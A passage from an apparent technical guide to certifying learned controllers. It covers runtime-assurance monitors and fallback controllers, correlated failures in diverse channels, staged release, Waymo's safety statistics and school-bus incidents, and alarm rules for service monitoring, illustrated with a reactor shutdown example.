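It would be easy to conclude that *w* is 9.7%, but the 90.3% is a share of equally sized cells, not of real encounters. Coverage was only about 75% for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right. If all encounters were of that kind, *w* would be about 25%, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 7,500 tests instead of 2,900. (Clavière and colleagues suggest using the map of unproved situations to decide when to switch to a more robust controller.)

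The reactor company can estimate *w* from its records, because sorting a past demand into the proved part or the remainder doesn't require running the policy on it. If 5 of its 5,000 recorded demands belong to the remainder, the estimate of *w* is 0.1%, but the true share could easily be twice that. If the company divides its 5% chance of error equally between the estimate of *w* and the tests, the upper bound on *w* is 0.23%, and it needs 85 tests instead of 29. It could skip the tests if its records alone showed that *w* is at most 0.01%, but that would take 29,956 recorded demands with none in the remainder, as many as in the original test.

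Demands that break the proof's assumptions also belong in the remainder, even if the verification program counted their readings as proved. In the barrier example, these include every sudden pump failure. If such failures make up another 0.1% of demands, *w* doubles to 0.2% and the company needs 59 tests, about half of them with a sudden pump failure.

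## Adding a monitor and a fallback controller

A policy that sometimes fails can still be part of a safe system if a simpler controller takes over in time. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the state of the plant, or each action the policy proposes, and switches to a fallback controller while recovery is still possible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified baseline.

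### The parts of the system

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written by a standards body mainly for drones, puts four parts around the unassured controller:

1. An input manager checks that sensor data are consistent before the other parts use them.
2. A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the controller or the aircraft with a trigger threshold.
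3. A recovery function produces commands intended to keep the aircraft safe.
4. A switch passes on commands from whichever source the monitor selects.

Engineers must develop these four parts to the level of assurance that the safety assessment demands, but they can develop the policy to a lower level. The developer can also change the policy after certification without redoing as much of the approval.

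*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that aircraft guidelines suggest building a level A system from a level C main channel and a level A monitor. EASA initially refuses machine learning at levels A and B, so an applicant might try this design to use a learned policy in a critical function, though EASA would have to agree.

### Where to switch

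ASTM distinguishes the outer bounds, which the system must never cross, from the trigger threshold inside them. For the reactor, the outer bound is 115 °C. In the vessel model used for the barrier function, a shutdown order comes in time if *T* + 5*r* is at most 112.5, where *T* is the temperature in °C and *r* is its rate of rise in °C per minute.

The monitor has to act before that point, allowing for sensor errors (2 degrees in this sum) and for any rise in the sum between checks. If it checks every second, the sum can rise by 0.12 between checks, so the threshold can be about 110.4. If it checks once a minute, the sum can rise by 7, so the threshold has to be 103.5. A harmless batch warming at 1 degree a minute would then trigger a shutdown at 98.5 °C instead of 105.4 °C, so a slow monitor shuts down more harmless batches.

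Switching to the fallback helps only in situations where the monitor can detect the danger and the fallback can still deal with it. ASTM calls these situations the system's coverage. The sudden pump failure in the barrier example is outside the coverage, however fast the monitor reacts. The certifier should ask for a list of situations outside the coverage, since the fallback adds no protection in them.

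In aircraft, the monitor may also return control to the policy once the policy's behaviour is acceptable again. Engineers then need a gap between the thresholds for taking control and returning it, like the one in Lake Mendocino's five-day forecast plan. Without that gap, control may pass back and forth every second.

### The cost of switching needlessly

Suppose 1 batch in 1,000 is a demand and the policy misses 1 demand in 100. The reactor then needs its monitor once in 100,000 batches. If the monitor also intervenes needlessly in 1 batch in 1,000, it spoils about 100 batches for every runaway it prevents. The monitor is still worthwhile if a runaway is worse than losing 100 batches, but the operators will hardly ever see it prevent one.

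In other systems a needless intervention can itself be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in May 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data and triggered an automatic reset. The roll rates were real, and the reset blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor worked as designed, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data.

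Suppressing false alarms can also block real warnings. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel although there was plenty in other tanks. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms, and say they would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. That could have given a much earlier warning and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

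### Ground collision avoidance in fighters

The best-known system of this kind in service is the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS. Its unassured controller is the pilot, who may faint in a hard turn or lose track of the ground. ASTM also uses ground collision avoidance as an example.

The aircraft's computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until a pilot aware of the danger would normally have pulled up already.

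The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014, and by 2019 it credited the system with saving at least seven pilots. One was a student who fainted during training over Arizona in 2016.

Those rescues are good evidence that a late takeover can work, but they don't give a failure rate. Even seven rescues in seven demands would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 35%. The fallback is also unusually simple, because pulling up is nearly always safe for a fighter about to hit the ground, whereas a car on a busy road has no manoeuvre that is nearly always safe.

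### Multiplying two failure rates

Suppose a policy and its monitor each miss 1 demand in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same demand 1 time in 10,000. If the monitor fails on 20% of the demands the policy misses, the rate is 1 in 500, twenty times worse. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{policy misses}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{policy misses})$$

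The 20% can arise even if the policy and the monitor share no parts or copied code. Suppose 5% of demands are hard, and the policy and the monitor each miss a fifth of those, independently, and none of the easy ones. Each then misses 1 demand in 100 overall, but both miss 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 of demands, or 1 in 500, which is 20% of the policy's misses. A miss by the policy is a sign that the demand was hard, so the monitor is more likely to miss it too.

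Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote the 27 programs mentioned earlier, which decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million inputs and checked the answers against those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

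Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if they had failed independently. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. If those two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

Some of the shared errors came from the same gap in knowledge. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the points are also on a line when the angle is 180 degrees.

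Knight and Leveson tested short programs written by students, and they warn that their result may not extend to other programs. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that in the same experiment, groups of three programs that voted were considerably more reliable on average than single programs. A certifier can therefore expect a second channel to help, but can't calculate how much by multiplying the two failure rates.

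### A channel that may be free of faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified. They consider a complex channel A, which sometimes fails, and a backup B that is simple enough to have a real chance of containing no faults at all. The idea came from Sizewell B, where either the main software system or the simpler hard-wired one can shut down the reactor. Let *p_A* be the share of demands that A misses, and *p_B* the probability that B contains a fault that could make it miss any demand. The argument has three steps:

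1. If B has no such fault, the system never misses a demand.
2. If B has one, assume the worst, that it misses every demand A misses.
3. Whether B has a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next, so once *p_A* is known, it gives no information about whether A will miss this particular demand.

The probability that the system misses a demand is therefore at most *p_A* × *p_B*. If A misses 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B has a fault, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

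In practice an assessor knows neither number exactly, and the doubts about them may be linked. If engineers misunderstood what the system must do, for example, both channels could be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes:

$$P(\text{system misses}) \le C + p_A\,p_B$$

They suggest a *C* of 1 in 100,000, which doubles the bound in the example to 2 in 100,000. Lowering *p_A* and *p_B* to 1 in 10,000 each would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be just above 1 in 100,000.

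They also cite a rule for confidence levels, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident in the figure for A and 90% confident in the figure for B can be 85% confident in their product.

The weak point is the estimate of *p_B*, the probability that B has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing the probability that a program is free of faults. A proof that B meets its specification supports a low value, but B can still fail if the specification is wrong.

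The reactor company could not use this argument for the 90 °C rule, which is known to act too late for some fast batches. A monitor that acts on *T* + 5*r* could be free of faults within the vessel model, but the model excludes sudden pump failures. If these failures make up 0.1% of demands and the company can't show that either channel handles them, *C* is 1 in 1,000, ten times the company's limit.

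### Keeping 90 °C as an outer limit

The company can still use the old rule in a way that needs no multiplication. The learned policy may shut a batch down before it reaches 90 °C, but if the batch gets that far, the old trip acts whatever the policy says. The combined system always shuts down at least as early as the old rule would have. If an earlier shutdown is never less effective, the system can miss only demands that the old rule would also have missed:

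$$P(\text{combined misses}) \le P(\text{old rule misses}) = 8.8 \text{ in } 100{,}000$$

The slow and fast batches show how this works. When the policy mistakes a fast batch for a slow one, it would wait until 95 °C and miss 1 in 100. The old trip now acts at 90 °C and misses only 4 in 10,000. If *e* is again the share of fast demands that the policy takes for slow ones, the combined miss rate is

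$$0.8 \times 0.00001 + 0.2\,\big[(1-e)\times 0.00001 + e \times 0.0004\big] = 0.00001 + 0.000078\,e$$

| Fast demands misjudged, *e* | Misses per 100,000, policy alone | Misses per 100,000, with the 90 °C limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 3.9% | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 21 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 201 | 8.8 |

There is no longer a break-even point, because even a policy that misjudges every fast batch does no worse than the old rule. The figures in between assume that mistakes are spread evenly over the fast batches. If the policy misjudged only the 4 in 10,000 fast batches that the old rule catches too late, the rate would already be 8.8 in 100,000, which is the highest it could be whichever batches the policy misjudged.

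The comparison with the old rule requires no tests of the policy's judgement, but the claim of 1 in 10,000 depends on evidence about the old rule. That rule missed 88 of the million demands in the earlier simulation, which gives a 95% upper bound of 10.5 in 100,000, slightly above the limit of 10. The company would need about 1.9 million demands with the same share of misses to bring the bound down to the limit.

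It could test the combined system instead. If *e* is 1%, the system would have a 72% chance of handling all 29,956 test demands without a miss. The old trip would protect the plant if the test demands did not represent real ones.

### The price of the limit

The company gives up the benefit of running slow batches hotter. Harmless batches that would have settled between 90 and 95 °C still end in a shutdown, as before. Moving the outer limit to 95 °C would avoid these shutdowns, but the guaranteed ceiling would then be 201 in 100,000, the miss rate of a 95 °C rule.

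The limit also doesn't prevent false shutdowns. Either controller can end a batch, so the combined system ends every harmless batch that the old rule would have ended, plus any that the policy stops early. The company still needs its separate limit on false actions, but that limit is much easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that the policy adds false shutdowns to at most 1 in 500 harmless batches, the company needs 1,497 harmless batches with no added false shutdown.

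The guarantee also requires the demands to stay the same and operators to keep rescuing overheating batches as often as before. If the share of fast demands doubles from 20% to 40%, the old rule's miss rate, and so the ceiling, rises to 16.6 in 100,000.

The old trip must also stay independent of the policy, with its own thermometer, logic and wiring, and the policy must not be able to delay or disable it. If engineers connect both to a new circuit that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and disables both when it fails, that alone could add 10 misses in 100,000 demands and more than double the ceiling.

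Finally, an early shutdown must work as well as a later one, and an unnecessary shutdown must not leave the inhibitor tank empty for the next batch.

### Learned failure predictors

The old trip is an easy monitor to specify because temperature is a good sign of danger. A drone that steers by camera has no equivalent threshold, so Farid, Snyder and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict from recent depth images whether the drone would crash (*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, 2022). If this network predicted a crash, the drone stopped and landed. Stopping took about half a second, so the prediction had to come at least ten images before the crash.

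They used 10,000 simulated environments to choose a starting distribution of predictors and another 10,000 to train it further and calculate the bound. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where *N* is the number of environments in the second set and *K* measures how far the further training moved the distribution. In one setting, the bound on wrong predictions was 12.8%, and the measured rate in simulation was 10.1%. With obstacles hidden behind others, the figures were 15.4% and 12.5%.

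In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor caught all 11 crashes that would have happened and stopped the drone needlessly three times. Catching 11 out of 11 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 24%.

These bounds are far too loose to certify directly that a failure is rare. With 10,000 environments and *δ* at 5%, the square-root term is at least 2%, even if *K* is zero. Total error, like accuracy, is a poor measure of how well a monitor handles rare failures, so Farid and colleagues also bound missed failures and false alarms separately.

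The bound on missed failures is the useful one for a certifier because it limits the monitor's miss rate on the demands the policy fails. Without it, the certifier would have to assume that the monitor's misses are independent of the policy's failures to get that rate. If the policy fails at most 1 demand in 1,000 and the monitor misses at most 10% of those failures, the combined system fails at most 1 in 10,000, provided that the fallback always works once the monitor calls it.

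But this doesn't save much testing. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 10% of policy failures, the company would need to observe 29 failures, all predicted in time. A policy that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands would take about 29,000 demands to produce that many, almost as many as the original test required.

The bounds also assume that the policy is fixed and that new environments are drawn independently from the same distribution as those in training. Retraining the policy or moving it to a plant with older pumps therefore invalidates them. The formula describes an average over predictors drawn at random from the trained distribution, but a manufacturer would probably install just one, which would need its own test on fresh data.

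*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice to use a fallback before release instead of during operation. It tests a learned policy for an industrial process and decides whether to deploy it, reject it or abstain. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the process. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method.

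A policy counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of scenarios, a limit 500 times looser than the reactor company's. The guarantee also assumes that the policy under test comes from the same source as the policies used for calibration, with no selection in between. A company that trained 20 policies and submitted the best one would break that assumption.

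## Releasing in stages and monitoring in service

All the evidence so far depends on assumptions about the demands the policy will face. The company can fully check these assumptions only by running the policy on real batches, but it can start with a few vessels.

Suppose the simulator is wrong and the policy, running without the old trip, misses 1 demand in 100. If the company installed it on all hundred vessels, which have 500 demands a year between them, there would be five runaways on average in the first year, compared with one every four years if it installed the policy on only five vessels.

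A first year without a miss on those five vessels would prove little, because 25 demands without a miss only rule out miss rates above about 11%. The pilot is much better at limiting harm than at measuring the miss rate. It can still test how the controller handles common events. If 1 batch in 1,000 is a demand, the five vessels take about three weeks to run the 1,497 harmless batches needed to check the limit on false shutdowns.

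### Matching exposure to confidence

Airlines have long put new aircraft into service gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests might provide a thousand flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million. An authority can't get evidence for a type's whole lifetime before certifying it, but it only needs enough confidence for perhaps the first six months and the few aircraft in service then. If those flights are safe, they provide evidence to support another six months with a larger fleet.

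Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. They forecast the chance of getting through a limited further period without a mishap, which takes much less evidence than a very low failure rate. The assessor first states *P*, the probability that the controller will never cause a mishap. After *T* demands without one, conservative Bayesian inference gives a chance of no mishap in the next *kT* demands of at least

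$$\min_{0\le x\le 1}\;\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x}$$

Here *x* is the chance that a faulty controller would have survived the first *T* demands. The table shows how far 95% confidence extends.

| Prior confidence *P* | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Further calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
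| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |

The last column is lower because a growing fleet uses up the permitted operation faster. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so

$$t_{\text{future}} = \left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t_{\text{past}}$$

For the reactor, suppose *P* is 92%. A clean year on five vessels gives 25 demands and supports 125 more, so the company could run 25 vessels in the second year. If that year is clean too, the total of 150 demands supports another 750, enough to run all hundred vessels for 18 months.

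A sudden expansion shortens the period that the forecast covers. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an operator runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. When the expansion starts, the forecast covers only the next ten months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the forecast always covers at least 15 months.

Few assessors could defend a 92% belief that a learned policy will never fail, but the method also works, approximately, with a belief that the failure rate is very low. A policy that misses 1 demand in 100,000 has less than a 1% chance of a miss in 750 demands, so the forecast barely changes. A single mishap removes all confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider this loss of confidence reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a strong warning, but not for a fleet so large that even an acceptable system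 will eventually have one.

*SCSC Talk* (2022), a lecture on the same idea, argues that relying on accident-free testing exposes road users to undue risk, even when developers also argue that the system is probably perfect. It makes the same objection to releasing updates in phases, and proposes extending use based on the safety case instead.

The objection is hard to answer for the first stage, because the forecast rests entirely on *P* until the controller enters service. If *P* is a guess, the people near the vessels bear the risk that it is wrong. A certifier can answer much of the objection by requiring the company to justify *P* from tests and proofs before the first stage, and to review the safety case before each later stage.

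### RAND's 275 million miles

Driverless cars are the largest current example of staged release. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. This is the source of the 275 million miles mentioned earlier. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the inputs, which are 95% confidence, no deaths and the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

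$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. One death during the test would raise that distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before release. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complains that they don't mention Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini, who made the same kind of argument about aircraft in 1993.

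Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in July.

That doesn't establish that Waymo's cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. The calculation assumes one unchanged system and no deaths, while Waymo's miles cover many software releases. The benchmark of 1.09 also covers all roads nationwide, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five areas. Waymo says its mileage is too small to compare deaths separately. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

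### What Waymo's mileage can decide

More common outcomes give a much clearer answer. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

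Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but with 95% confidence the long-run average for that distance is below eight, still far fewer than 58. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to support a firm conclusion about every type of crash. It had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, a difference that could easily be chance.

Researchers at Waymo build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because if two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, each has crashed once in 100 miles, but counting crashes would give a rate of one per 200 miles.

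They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. The conclusion holds without this adjustment, though the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The benchmark still includes drunk drivers and old cars, and the mileage data don't allow an adjustment for time of day. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in general and 86% fewer than human drivers in recent-model cars.

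Waymo chose the method and makes the comparison itself, but it publishes the data, and an official of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has praised it for doing so. The journalist Andrew Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The crash table leaves out dangerous driving that does not end in a crash.

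### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 cases of Waymo's cars driving past such buses in Austin, where cameras on the buses recorded them, and nine in Atlanta. Waymo says none of the Austin cases involved a collision, so they do not count towards its crash rates.

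Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall on 10 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) cites a letter in which the Austin school district counted five incidents in November after software updates. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused.

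In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency opened it because "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo reports no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny.

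Most of the incidents happened after the update, so it didn't eliminate the problem. It may still have had some effect, because Waymo's cars were driving more miles by then and probably met more buses. To find out, investigators would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the update.

In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo defends its cars by saying that they meet thousands of school buses a week and behave better around them than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in the Austin district. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so total violations alone can't show which is safer.

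A certificate for the learned policy alone might not count a failure that involves a remote worker, just as it might not count the reactor's stuck valve. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past.

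### An alarm rule for the reactor

The reactor company should decide before release how many failures will trigger a review of the certificate, because after a failure, managers who want to keep the policy running will have a reason to call the failure exceptional.

Suppose the company divides service into blocks of 2,000 demands and reviews the certificate at the second missed shutdown in any block. At the certified limit of 1 in 10,000, it expects 0.2 misses per block, and the chance of two or more is

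$$1-e^{-0.2}(1+0.2) \approx 1.8\%$$

If the policy is ten times worse, the company expects two misses per block.

| Review at | Alarms per block at the certified limit | Alarms per block at ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| First miss | 18% | 86% |
| Second miss | 1.8% | 59% |
| Third miss | 0.1% | 32% |

Engineers should still investigate the first miss, since every vessel runs the same policy. A second miss puts the certified failure rate in doubt, and the company can then return all vessels to the 90 °C rule until the review is finished.

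With fixed blocks, one miss at the end of a block and another at the start of the next don't trigger a review. The company can catch such pairs by starting a review whenever two misses occur within 2,000 consecutive demands. For a policy at the certified limit, a false alarm would then occur after about 130 years on average. A policy ten times worse would trigger the alarm after about 4.3 years.

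It would be dangerous to let a bad policy run for four years and cause two runaways before discovering it. The company can get an earlier warning by counting a more common event. Suppose it keeps the old 90 °C trip as an outer limit, and the safety case predicts that this trip will stop one fast batch a year because the policy misjudged it. If that prediction is right, a review triggered by the fourth such batch in a year would be a false alarm in about 1.9% of years. If the misjudgements became ten times as common, they would trigger a review within the year 99% of the time, probably before any runaway.

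A driverless car passing a stopped school bus is a warning of the same kind. It happens more often than a car hitting a child, and a camera can record it.

### What a new version may inherit

The forecast and the alarm both assume that the policy and its conditions of use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues allow an assessor to use the old record if there is convincing evidence that an update doesn't reduce safety. But they warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

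Waymo combines the data from all its releases because dividing the miles among them would weaken the statistics. This is a reasonable way to measure how its service has affected road safety so far, but it is less informative about the release now on the road. Suppose one release stays in use for three months and covers 51 million miles. At Waymo's average rates, the company would expect about 34 injury crashes. A doubling of the injury crash rate would be obvious, but a 30% rise might be mistaken for chance. The company would expect only about 0.5 serious crashes, so even a doubling of that rate would probably go unnoticed.

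A change plan of the kind the FDA authorises can set the rules for each update in advance. For the reactor, the plan could require four steps:

1. Test the new version on fresh simulated demands.
2. Run it beside the old version on all vessels without letting it act, and examine every disagreement.
3. Let it control five vessels, then more as clean operation accumulates.
4. Keep the old version ready, and return to it if the alarm goes off.

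The second step puts nobody at risk but, like the old rule's service logs, it can't show what would have followed a disagreement.

The plan also has to specify whether the alarm count resets when the policy is updated. If the company restarts the count with each yearly update, a policy ten times worse than certified would have only a 9% chance of triggering the alarm in each version's 500 demands. Over four years, the total chance would be about 32%, compared with 59% for a single count over all 2,000 demands. Past misses should therefore stay in the count until engineers show that they have removed the cause.

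### Failures missing from the record

An alarm also depends on operators recording the failures. If they report only half of the missed shutdowns, the chance that a policy ten times worse triggers the alarm in a block falls from 59% to 26%. Runaways are hard to hide, but operators could easily leave out the near misses that give earlier warning.

A record can also include every failure but not its type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a driverless car's monitor, which can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. In the main example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict accuracy target and wants to reach 95% confidence by watching it operate.

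Leaving the type of error out of the log makes no difference until there is a failure, but after one failure it can matter a great deal. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the log records the type of error, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log records only "failure", the calculation gives about a thousandth of that number.

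The difference arises because the assessor's belief is mainly about the total error rate. A good monitor might almost never miss a needed intervention, and nearly all of its rare errors might be needless ones. One missed intervention would then be strong evidence that the monitor isn't good, but an assessor who doesn't know the type of error can't use that evidence. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor makes only one type of error, no number of later successes restores the confidence.

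Salako and Muhammad address this by calculating the confidence for every possible mix of error types and using the lowest result. With two unlabelled failures, the assessor would calculate it for two missed interventions, for two needless ones, and for one of each. The results apply only between significant updates, and the analysis doesn't cover wrong labels or unrecorded failures.

Even a few unclassified cases can affect a small count. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as a serious injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one. If three such crashes turned out to be serious, its count of serious-injury crashes would rise from 3 to 6, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 95% to 90%.

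A second, independent record can help estimate how many failures are missing from the first. Suppose operators log 15 near misses, a separate temperature recorder finds 20, and 12 appear in both. The operators logged 12 of the recorder's 20, which suggests that they log about 60% of all near misses. The true total is then about 15/0.6 = 25, including two that neither record contains. This estimate assumes that the two records miss events independently. If both depend on the same thermometer and it reads too low, the true total could be much higher.
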